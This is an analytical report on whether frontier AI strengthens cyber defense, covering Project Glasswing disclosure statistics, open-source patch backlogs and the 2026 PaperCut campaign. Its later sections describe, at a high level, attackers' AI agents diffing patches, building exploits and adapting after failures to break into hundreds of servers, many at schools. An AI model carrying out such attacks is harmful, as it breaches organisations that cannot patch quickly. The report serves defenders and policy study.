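Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, treats the launch of Project Glasswing as a natural experiment, an event that happens to sort firms into groups as a researcher might. Anthropic picked large US producers of widely used software, so the sorting wasn't random. But its terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models, so Chinese vendors such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda could not have joined. These vendors make similar products but had weaker models for finding vulnerabilities in them. On ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and one of the best Chinese models scored 21.4.

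Mosk gathered 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all from CVE records and the rest from China's national database. The main comparison covers 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms for six months before and six months after the launch.

A simple before-and-after count would mix the effect of Mythos with everything else that changed in 2026. The method Mosk uses, difference-in-differences, removes changes that both groups share. Suppose a Glasswing firm goes from 30 published flaws a month to 80 while a Chinese firm goes from 5 to 6. The Glasswing firm's count has grown by a factor of 2.67 and the Chinese firm's by 1.2, so the growth left to explain is 2.67 / 1.2, or about 2.2. Mosk does this for all 280 firms at once with the equation

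log(1 + *N*) = firm level + month level + *β* × access,

where *N* is the number of flaws a firm published in a month and "access" is 1 once the firm has Mythos and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 keeps months with no published flaws in the calculation.

The result can be trusted only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Chinese vendors are an awkward comparison because since 2021 they have had to report flaws to the government within two days. If the authorities had reacted to Mythos by holding flaws back, the Glasswing firms' growth would look too large. But Chinese disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193 after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for them. Mosk also repeated the test with a pretend launch date one year earlier and found no effect.

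### More than twice as many flaws

The estimate of *β* is 0.784, which means the Glasswing firms published about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have without access, or roughly 36 more per firm each month on top of an average of 29. The estimate is rough because there are only 13 firms, and the plausible range is an increase of about 40% to 240%. The rise started in March, when partners were already trying the model.

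High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and flaws that an attacker can use remotely without a password about doubled. The increase didn't come simply from firms publishing old reports they had held back. The median time from reserving a CVE identifier to publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of records that had waited more than three months didn't change.

The size of the increase depends a lot on the comparison. It is only about 40% relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. That comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June, and the effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. At least one of the 26, Cloudflare, seems to have had the model before June, which would make the effect of access look too small. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress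 report from 22 May, gives Cloudflare as an example of a partner that had already found 2,000 bugs.

Other AI tools complicate the comparison with China. Chinese firms were also barred from Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February. When Mosk allows for a separate change in that month, the increase after Mythos falls from 120% to about 63%. Microsoft also had its own system, which combines more than 100 AI agents. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that the system helped find 16 Windows flaws, too few to explain much of the increase. Leaving Microsoft out barely changes Mosk's estimate.

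Flaws found by the Glasswing firms' own teams account for only about a third of the total rise, which is harder to square with the headline result. Flaws credited to those teams rose eightfold, from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which is good evidence that Mythos helped. But reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, and nearly doubled relative to Chinese firms, even though independent researchers had no access to Mythos. Some of the outsiders may have worked for other partners, but many were newcomers with no credited finds in 2024 who may well have been using public models on the best-known software. If so, some of the rise Mosk attributes to Glasswing would have happened without it.

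For an operator, it makes little difference which model found a flaw. The more important question is whether vendors could fix them all.

### Did vendors fall behind?

Mosk measured fixing speed using 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, had reported between October 2025 and June 2026. Before Glasswing's launch, participating vendors typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw. Afterwards they were, if anything, slightly quicker relative to other vendors, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which package fixes and pass them on to users, kept their median delay at one day.

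This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the queue model, in which a doubling of discoveries leaves vendors' programmers permanently behind. However, the Zero Day Initiative publishes an advisory only after the vendor ships a fix, and Mosk's other measures also start from published flaws. A vendor that has found 500 flaws and fixed 50 can therefore look punctual, because these measures can miss the other 450.

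There may be many such unfixed flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, and most had not yet been disclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month at the 13 firms. Mosk accepts that, for flaws nobody outside the firms can see, the limit may be the capacity to fix them.

Some of those flaws will never appear in the public records, because a company can fix its online services itself, without customers such as a water utility having to install anything. Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs included 400 serious ones, but Mosk's data contain no CVE records for the company in April or May.

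### What attackers did with the additional flaws

Mosk matched the published flaws with the catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA and VulnCheck. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers used within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The two comparison groups give similar results, though they disagree about which changes are statistically significant:

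| Change at Glasswing firms | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | +120% | +40% |
| Share exploited within one month | −0.9 points | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| Share exploited within three months | −0.8 points (not significant) | −1.2 points |
| Share already exploited at disclosure | −0.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Number exploited within three months | too few cases | no significant change |

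The last row matters most. Of the flaws that the Glasswing firms published each month, attackers used about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. That is 1.7% of the flaws if the firms publish 380 a month, and 1% if they publish 630. The share therefore fell without any attacks being prevented, because attackers left most of the additional flaws alone.

Attackers may have ignored those flaws because they had enough to work with already. The additional flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard prediction score. Public code for exploiting the Glasswing firms' flaws also rose roughly in line with disclosures, relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws. If AI increases that capacity, the unused exploits could become a problem for anyone who still hasn't installed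 the fixes.

The finding of no change is also weakest for the attacks that threaten slow operators. Mosk says the counts rule out a doubling, which is true of the three-month total. But for flaws that attackers first used after disclosure, when a prompt patch would have stopped them, the margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 80% to almost a tripling. The post-launch data in that calculation cover only flaws published in April and May. The finding therefore doesn't show that publishing more flaws is safe for an operator that takes 60 days to install a fix.

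Three months of follow-up is fairly adequate for the Glasswing firms' own products, where about three-quarters of known exploitation starts within 90 days of a flaw's publication. It would miss much more exploitation of other vendors' products. In Chinese products, for example, the exploited flaws were mostly in routers and cameras, and the first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication. Small organisations have many such devices, which are slow to get updates.

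### Fewer zero-days?

Glasswing's clearest potential benefit is that vendors find flaws before attackers do. The share of flaws that attackers were already using at disclosure (zero-days) fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms. But the share would fall even if Mythos stopped no attacks, because scanning adds many flaws to the total that vendors found without anyone noticing an attack, which is how they often learn of zero-days.

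The number of zero-days didn't fall significantly. Mosk thinks it may be too early to see a fall, because attackers probably had most of the zero-days they used between April and September ready before the launch. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect this soon.

If the number does fall later, the drop may overstate how much the utility gains. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw that attackers would have discovered next year, and the utility still hasn't installed the fix by then. Attackers could still exploit the flaw, but researchers would count the attack as the use of a known flaw instead of a zero-day.

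### More fixes for operators to install

The average number of flaws published each month has grown enormously for some vendors and hardly at all for others:

| Vendor | Before the launch | April–May 2026 | June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Cisco | 28 | 30 | 75 |
| Broadcom, including VMware | 12 | 21 | 72 |
| Linux Foundation | 9 | 13 | 10 |

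These are Mosk's raw counts, and Mythos didn't cause all of the growth. Most of Microsoft's fixes arrive in one monthly update, which laptops usually install automatically. An office whose staff postpone it for a month now leaves about six times as many flaws unpatched as before, though attackers will use only a few of them. Cisco's and Broadcom's increases are smaller but may cause more work, because staff often update routers and servers by hand.

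Mosk's study doesn't show whether they did that work, because it covers disclosure and vendors' fixes and, as Mosk states, doesn't observe whether or when users installed anything. It therefore can't settle whether the gap between rich and poor organisations is widening. The catalogues also count exploited flaws, not victims. If attackers kept using 6.5 new flaws a month but used each one against twice as many slow operators, the utilities would suffer far more break-ins, and every figure in Mosk's paper would stay the same.

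The programme also changed which vendors outside researchers work on. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams, most of them individuals, who look for flaws in other companies' software, often for a bounty. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected, and about two and a half times as many as expected in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were just as likely to stay active. These changes are small in absolute terms. The decline is about one Glasswing flaw per researcher every two years, and part of it may continue an earlier trend.

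Mosk regards this move as a benefit to the rest of the software world. This is probably true when the other vendor has programmers to spare, but a small maker of pump controllers that suddenly hears from several skilled researchers may not be able to fix what they report. Mosk doesn't measure fixing times separately for vendors of that size.

### What happened in open-source projects

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies build into their products. By its May update, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects with Mythos Preview and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, with occasional help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical and confirmed that 1,587 were real.

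Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic has since updated its public count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. Both sets cover flaws of every severity, so they aren't comparable with the 75 out of 530.

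| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched more than 500 flaws in just over five months, and the patched share doubled. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of fixes, 217, and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. In its public ledger, Anthropic gives 217 findings the status "fixed" but counts 629 for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of patching. VulnCheck also divides its 217 by all 37,966 possible flaws, but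 Anthropic has never reported most of these to anyone, so maintainers can't be blamed for not fixing them.

VulnCheck's count of attacks is more useful. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two of the flaws. This agrees with Mosk's finding that attackers have so far mostly ignored flaws found with AI.

### Schneier's doubts

The security writer Bruce Schneier criticised the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, said there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

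Anthropic's main explanation for the low patch count was that most of the reports were recent, and maintainers conventionally get 90 days. That was reasonable in May but is less so now. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those 1,596 reports, leaving at least 61% with no known patch after more than five months. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because some reports were duplicates or mistakes and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without Anthropic noticing. Still, Schneier was right that the 90-day window was not enough to explain the missing patches.

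The complaint about secrecy is harder to settle, because outsiders can't check whether a finding is real or serious until Anthropic releases the details. Publishing an unpatched flaw in detail would help attackers, so Anthropic first publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding. Once the details come out, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic hasn't changed them.

In June VulnCheck noticed that, among the readable entries, several flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. The maintainer may have found the flaw independently, or another researcher may have found it first, as the security company AISLE did with a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a patch now counts only if it came after the report, and the November update removed many duplicates from the totals.

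In the independent tests that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits than the public models of the time, which is evidence against Schneier's view of the model's quality. But cheaper models can find many of the same flaws if people run them often enough, so Schneier may be right that Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws mattered less than the publicity suggested.

### Why companies coped better than volunteers

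Part of the contrast comes from when each count starts. Mosk starts counting when a flaw reaches a vendor through the Zero Day Initiative or when the vendor makes it public, so flaws that Microsoft finds in its own code aren't counted until Microsoft discloses them. Anthropic starts counting when it sends a report to a volunteer. Large vendors might look worse too if they had to list all their known, unfixed flaws.

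The companies have advantages, though. They pay people to fix flaws, and a team that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it without first reporting it to a stranger and waiting for an answer. Anthropic says this is largely why users of Claude Security, its scanning product for business customers, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an ordinary public model. The open-source projects had patched 97 by the same date.

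Volunteers also have to work out which reports are worth their time. In Cornelißen's account, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, received five "confirmed" flaws from a Mythos scan in May. After hours of checking, only one remained, and its severity was low. VulnCheck reports that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic because they did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only if they are filed publicly, because of what its developers called an "avalanche".

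Those results look inconsistent with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of checked findings are real because that rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed. It also includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without such a review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. This gets reports out faster, but it moves the checking from people Anthropic pays to people who are mostly unpaid. Some of the 4,458 unpatched reports therefore won't describe flaws that need a patch.

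Careful checking may help more than sending fewer reports. Cornelißen's group runs a small AI search in which someone verifies each flaw and attaches a demonstration before sending it. The group reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, an average of eight per project, which is slightly more than Anthropic's 7.5. Maintainers have fixed 80% of those 120 flaws. The comparison is loose, because the two groups chose different projects, Anthropic sent many of its reports recently, and popular projects also receive reports from many other finders. Still, it suggests that maintainers can handle a similar number of reports when they don't have to check whether each one is real.

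In October Anthropic began offering free, regular scans to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that human checking remains the bottleneck, and participating projects receive reports that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service for projects "already able to keep up" with serious reports, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed. That advice is sensible, but it means the best-run projects get the most help finding flaws, and the gap between banks and water utilities also exists among the projects that write their software.

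Money might narrow that divide. At the launch, Anthropic pledged $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using its models. In August it added a $35 million fund, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Companies that sell open-source software also do some of the repairs. Red Hat has opened a clearing house for this work to all its customers, according to Poireault's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026), but a small utility is unlikely to be one of them.

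Open-source projects are also under more time pressure than companies because they do much of their work in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If a volunteer posts a fix on Monday but doesn't release the new version until Friday, attackers may have four days to exploit the flaw before users can install the fix.

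### Patches written by AI

If people can't write fixes fast enough, AI could write them. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested this on open-source code. In the final in August 2025, the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. Models have improved a lot since then, so drafting a patch is probably no longer the hard part of fixing a flaw.

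Contest organisers can judge a patch by running tests, because they know exactly which flaws they planted. A maintainer has to make sure the patch removes the cause of the flaw, doesn't break rarely used features, and is something the project can maintain for years. Claude Security also proposes fixes, and its users patched quickly, but they were changing their own code and had staff to review the result.

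An AI-written patch therefore helps most when it comes with a verified report and the project has time to review it. It shortens an operator's wait for an update, but the operator still has to install it.

### Flaws outside the programme

Since the launch, researchers have used models unconnected to Glasswing to find important flaws. In October, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two flaws in PHP, a language behind about 70% of websites, that people had missed for more than a decade. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks, airlines* (2026) reports that companies and government agencies took websites offline as a precaution. A charity whose donations page runs on PHP could have done the same only if someone there knew the page used PHP.

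TechSpot also covers flaws in Java that the start-up Calif found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Calif told Oracle in October, and Oracle released a fix in November after government agencies and several of the largest technology companies helped coordinate the repairs. CISA then urged organisations to update every system running Java. Oracle took about a month to release the fix, but operators will take much longer to apply it because Java is embedded in so many other products. PHP has no owner with Oracle's resources. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, argues that fixing PHP's October flaws is only a beginning and that shared software needs sustained investment.

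The findings that look worst for hospitals and utilities came from the security company Forescout in November. Its researchers used generally available Claude models to examine ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them*, reports that they confirmed 99 flaws. Of these, 66 were new, and about half of the new ones were of high or critical severity. The software is in medical devices, industrial equipment and network hardware, and Siemens has confirmed that three of its building controller lines are affected.

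Forescout's system first scanned for suspicious code using 32 rules that the researchers had drawn from earlier investigations. AI agents then judged whether an attacker could reach that code, and finally the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw. This produced 312 distinct candidates, about two-thirds of which turned out to be wrong or unconfirmed. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80.

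In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, Geller (2026) reports Forescout's estimate that the same work would have taken nine months without AI. That comparison favours the AI because it leaves out the time spent building the system, and the researchers had already studied seven of the ten stacks in an earlier project. The cost of the models is more informative, at $1,200 to $2,300 in total, or at most about $23 per confirmed flaw. Attackers could afford that too, though they would also need the expertise to build the system.

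Fixing these flaws will be much slower, because each fix has to go through both the maker of the stack and the maker of the device. In November, several vendors were still working out whether their products were affected. Some of the devices are discontinued and have no vendor left to patch them. Faster fixes at Microsoft or Google don't help a hospital that has one of these discontinued devices. Before the hospital can isolate or replace it, somebody has to find out which network software it contains.

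## Reports of AI-assisted attacks on slow patchers

On 27 August 2026, PaperCut, whose software manages printing in schools, universities and offices, warned customers that attackers were breaking into PaperCut servers through flaws the company hadn't known about. Four days later, an attacker began using AI agents to exploit the same flaws. By the end of 2 September, the agents had broken into at least 440 servers, nearly half of them in education. The campaign shows that schools and charities can be breached when a working exploit appears within days of a fix.

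### Four days from warning to attack

Two security companies reconstructed the campaign largely by studying the attacker's systems. GreyNoise (2026), which runs decoy systems to watch attackers, had been tracking one of the attacker's machines since July. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026) traces a PaperCut break-in to the same machine and reports that the attacker had left its files open to the public.

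On the afternoon of 31 August (UTC), the attacker downloaded PaperCut's advisory and copies of the software from before and after the fix, and used AI to compare them and build an exploit. The attacker broke into a real server in Australia just under four hours after starting, and had full control of the victim's network about two hours later. The main campaign began at 08:30 the next morning. Hundreds of agents, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside OpenAI's Codex programming tool, broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.

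GreyNoise traced the 440 servers to 395 named organisations in 48 countries, plus some it couldn't identify. In its breakdown by sector, full control means an administrator account that governs the whole network:

| Sector | Servers broken into | Login details harvested | Full control of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 204 | 129 | 7 |
| Non-profit and religious bodies | 21 | 16 | 2 |
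| Manufacturing, energy and utilities | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Government | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Health and social care | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Finance and insurance | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| All others | 179 | 115 | 3 |
| Total | 440 | 280 | 12 |

The attacker doesn't seem to have singled out schools. GreyNoise thinks the victims reflect who buys PaperCut, and an older count supports this. FBI and CISA's *Malicious Actors Exploit CVE-2023-27350 in PaperCut MF and NG* (2023) put education's share of the internet-exposed PaperCut servers in the United States at about 68%, higher than its 46% share of the servers in GreyNoise's table. The attacker had also told the agents to avoid 28 countries, yet 20 of the servers were in those countries, so the victims can't have been chosen very carefully.

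Once the agents were inside, schools and colleges don't seem to have been easier to steal login details from than other organisations. The agents harvested them from 63% of the education servers and 64% of the rest. But the table groups servers by sector rather than by the size of the organisation, so a village school and a university with its own security team both count as education. It therefore can't show whether poorer organisations fared worse.

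### Would faster patching have helped?

PaperCut released its first emergency patch less than five days before the main campaign, according to the company's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026). A British firm that followed a policy of updating within 14 days could still have lost its server. In England, the patch came out after 5 p.m. on a Thursday, the following Monday was a bank holiday, and the agents started at 9:30 a.m. on Tuesday. School technicians there had one working day to install it, during the summer holidays.

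By this standard nearly everyone is a slow patcher, since even Qualys' paying customers leave most listed flaws open for more than a week.

Patching at once didn't guarantee safety either. In *Behind the scenes* (2026), PaperCut's chief executive explains that the company skipped its usual manual tests on real printers to get a patch out quickly. That patch was inadequate, as Greig reports in *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (2026), and PaperCut replaced it within a day. The emergency patches also broke some customers' login systems. A third patch repaired the logins and closed further holes, but it came out eight minutes before the agents started. Rapid7 warned in *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) that anyone with either of the earlier patches was "not fully protected".

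It is unclear how many of the 440 servers had an emergency patch, or whether the agents' method worked on those that did. An operator that waited for a fully tested version would not have had it until 10 September, eight days after the last recorded break-in.

PaperCut issued no patch for version 23 or older, so customers on those versions first had to upgrade to a newer one. *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026), by the security company Huntress, found that 47% of the roughly 2,500 installations Huntress tracks were that old. PaperCut offered temporary licences to customers whose own had expired, which removed one cost of upgrading, but customers still needed someone to plan the upgrade and carry it out.

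PaperCut told customers to block access to the server from the internet, a much simpler defence that was available from the first day and worked for every version. Field Effect's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Chained in Active Attacks* (2026) notes that the software doesn't need public access for normal use. Servers are exposed because staff want to print or manage the system remotely, an outside contractor needs access, or someone set them up that way years ago. A small school that relies on a contractor may well have one of these reasons. Changing a firewall rule takes minutes, but somebody has to read the warning and know where to find the rule.

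### What limited the damage

GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening, meaning basic protective settings and tools, still works against AI agents. It saw the agents fail against a server behind a Cloudflare web firewall. Only 12 organisations lost control of their whole network, but this is weaker evidence because the attacker hadn't followed up all the break-ins when GreyNoise last looked. Where the agents gained full control, they took between 5 and 144 minutes.

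In some networks, the agents extended their access through Windows flaws from 2021 that the organisation still hadn't patched. In others, the PaperCut print software was running on the machine that controls the network, or had an administrator's full rights. A two-week patching policy would have been too slow for the new PaperCut flaws, but it would have closed the old Windows flaws years earlier and so kept some break-ins from spreading.

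In the attacker's notes, Blackpoint also found a list of 291 failed targets from 1 September. On 60 of them, the attacker's code ran but couldn't create an administrator account, in 19 cases because Windows denied permission. Another 161 never returned the expected output, possibly because a security product intervened or because the attacker's program had a bug. On other servers, security software repeatedly blocked the attacker's tools.

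Some of this protection was temporary. The attacker's program could attack 200 targets at once and retry failed attacks for up to 100 rounds. Between rounds, the AI helped work out why attacks had failed and change the program. After one such change, the attacker completed the attack on eight more servers. A partial fix that blocks one standard attack may not work for long against an attacker who keeps adjusting the method.

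Two cases from education best illustrate the difference that money and staff can make. A university was the first customer to report a break-in to PaperCut. It could not have patched, because no patch existed, but its monitoring detected the intruder and its security team isolated the server almost immediately. This also saved the logs PaperCut used to work out the attack. At an American high school, the agents went from first access to full control of the network in seven minutes, and few schools have anyone watching closely enough to react in that time.

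### What the AI agents added

Nothing made public links the first attacks to AI, though PaperCut says it doesn't know who the attackers were or what they wanted. Huntress saw one of these attacks on 26 August, the day before PaperCut's warning. A different group was probably behind the September campaign, since that group began by downloading the advisory.

AI wasn't the only thing that made the later campaign possible either. By 31 August, anyone could download a ready-made exploit for the same flaws in Metasploit, a widely used security-testing toolkit. Blackpoint found that the attacker switched to this version when the original exploit proved unreliable. A skilled person could have built a scanner around it without AI and broken into many of the same servers.

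GreyNoise and Blackpoint describe the attacker's role slightly differently. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026) quotes a GreyNoise statement that the "overwhelming majority" of tasks were autonomous, with only a handful of human interruptions. Blackpoint's files show a person giving requests, interrupting long scans and deciding what to try next, and the company stresses that they are not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation. Both accounts can be true, since a person can direct a campaign while agents carry out nearly all the steps.

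Blackpoint also says that no technique in the campaign was new and that AI mainly saved labour. The agents kept notes on what had worked, so a later session could pick up where an earlier one had stopped. This is close to what Murphy and Stone predicted. In the attack-cost model, it lowers the cost of each attempt, which makes even a charity's print server worth attacking. The attacker's goal is still unknown. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the plan was to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to others, so the harm to victims may be limited to rebuilding a server or may be much more serious.

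### The same product in 2023, and hospitals in 2017

Attackers have hit schools through PaperCut before, without AI agents. According to the FBI and CISA, PaperCut fixed an earlier flaw in March 2023, and attackers began using it in mid-April. In early May, a ransomware gang called Bl00dy broke into networks across the education sector, stole data and locked files. Greig reports that the criminal group Clop and an Iranian state-backed group also used PaperCut flaws that year. PaperCut's chief executive says the first attackers did less harm than those who came after details of the flaw were public, which is why the company hurried this year.

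The 2026 attacks followed much the same pattern but faster, and AI isn't the only reason for the shorter delay. In 2023 the fix came out weeks before any known attack, and many attackers may not have noticed it. In 2026 PaperCut had to announce at the outset that someone was already using the flaws, so every other attacker could learn that a working method existed. There is no comparable count of victims for 2023, so we can't tell from the two campaigns how many more servers the agents reached than people would have.

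The 2017 WannaCry attack is a useful baseline for hospitals. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one vulnerable machine to the next. Microsoft had released a fix for supported versions of Windows 59 days before the attack. The National Audit Office, which checks British government spending, found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Every infected organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, although the NHS's technology body had sent alerts in March and April. As with PaperCut, better firewall settings would have protected even those that hadn't patched.

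| | WannaCry, 2017 | PaperCut, 2023 | PaperCut, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from fix to mass attack | 59 days | about 2 to 6 weeks | under 5 days |
| Would a 14-day patching policy have helped? | yes | yes, in most cases | no, except against older flaws |
| Attackers' use of AI | none known | none known | established |

WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers within days, so an attack doesn't need AI to spread quickly or to hurt slow patchers most. But WannaCry succeeded only where one fixed method worked, and unlike the PaperCut attacker's program, it could not adapt after a failed attempt. It also relied on a powerful exploit that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published, whereas the PaperCut attacker in 2026 needed only an advisory, two versions of a print program and an afternoon's work.

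The hospitals hit in 2017 had almost two months to install a fix, and better patching would have saved them. Three campaigns are far too few to establish a trend, but if five days becomes normal, better patching alone would not be enough. Hospitals would also have to keep more systems off the internet and notice intruders sooner.

### Official warnings in the autumn

Later reports suggest that the PaperCut campaign wasn't an isolated case. None of them separates small victims from large ones, and some give much stronger evidence than others that attackers used AI.

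Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a post on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using programs designed for testing a client's defences, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency named one such program, Artex, and said organisations "across multiple sectors" had reported incidents. The agency is well placed to know, since one of the post's authors handles incidents, but "a marked rise" doesn't show how large the increase was.

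The agency also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. This may explain an apparent conflict with its message three weeks earlier. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that vendors were by then fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, yet experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. If agents mostly go after old weaknesses, attacks can increase while the newly found flaws go largely unused, as Mosk and VulnCheck also found. Organisations with years of missed updates would then be in more danger than the new discoveries alone suggest.

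NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI. The phrase could describe either organisations that chose to save money or those that had none to spend.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is roughly eight times as many a day. People think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count doesn't establish that. One break-in at a contractor could also produce a separate report from each of its clients, so the number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

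On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). The FBI has access to investigations, and it states the use of AI as a fact. But an attacker can target an organisation without getting in, so the warning doesn't establish that the attacks succeeded. It also doesn't establish that poorer organisations were hit harder, because critical infrastructure includes both national power companies and town water utilities.

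AI companies can be more certain, because they can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations over six months in which criminals, suspected state-sponsored groups and political activists used Claude. It also uses the speed, scale and depth of each operation to try to estimate uplift, meaning how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have without it. The PaperCut reports lack this comparison. Anthropic can make it only for its own models, and the PaperCut attacker used another company's model.

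### Tests on industrial controllers

Water utilities appear in these reports mainly through laboratory tests. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports a study in which Claude helped develop ways to attack controllers that water utilities and other industries use. AI's role in such a test is certain because the testers supplied it, but there are no real victims. A laboratory also lacks the obstacles an attacker would face at a real site, such as manual overrides and a technician who notices that a pump has stopped.

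The July attacks on exposed controllers at American water systems didn't require anything so sophisticated. They may have caused little disruption because few attackers know what to do with a pump controller once they reach it. If AI can supply that knowledge, a utility that has so far come to little harm from an exposed controller could be in much more danger, even if nothing at the site changes.

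Two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) sums up the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. A utility's only technician can take a controller off the internet once, but can't drop all other work to patch within hours every time a fix comes out.

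### The missing denominator

The PaperCut reports count victims but not the servers that escaped. To say whether schools were in more danger than other customers, one would have to divide the victims in each group by the exposed servers in that group. Field Effect put the number of PaperCut servers reachable from the internet at about 1,000 on 31 August, and the attacker had a list of 1,005 addresses that day. Nobody has published education's share of those 1,000, and the answer depends on it completely:

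| Education's share of 1,000 exposed servers | Share of education servers broken into | Share of other servers broken into |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 34% |
| 46% | 44% | 44% |
| 68% | 30% | 74% |

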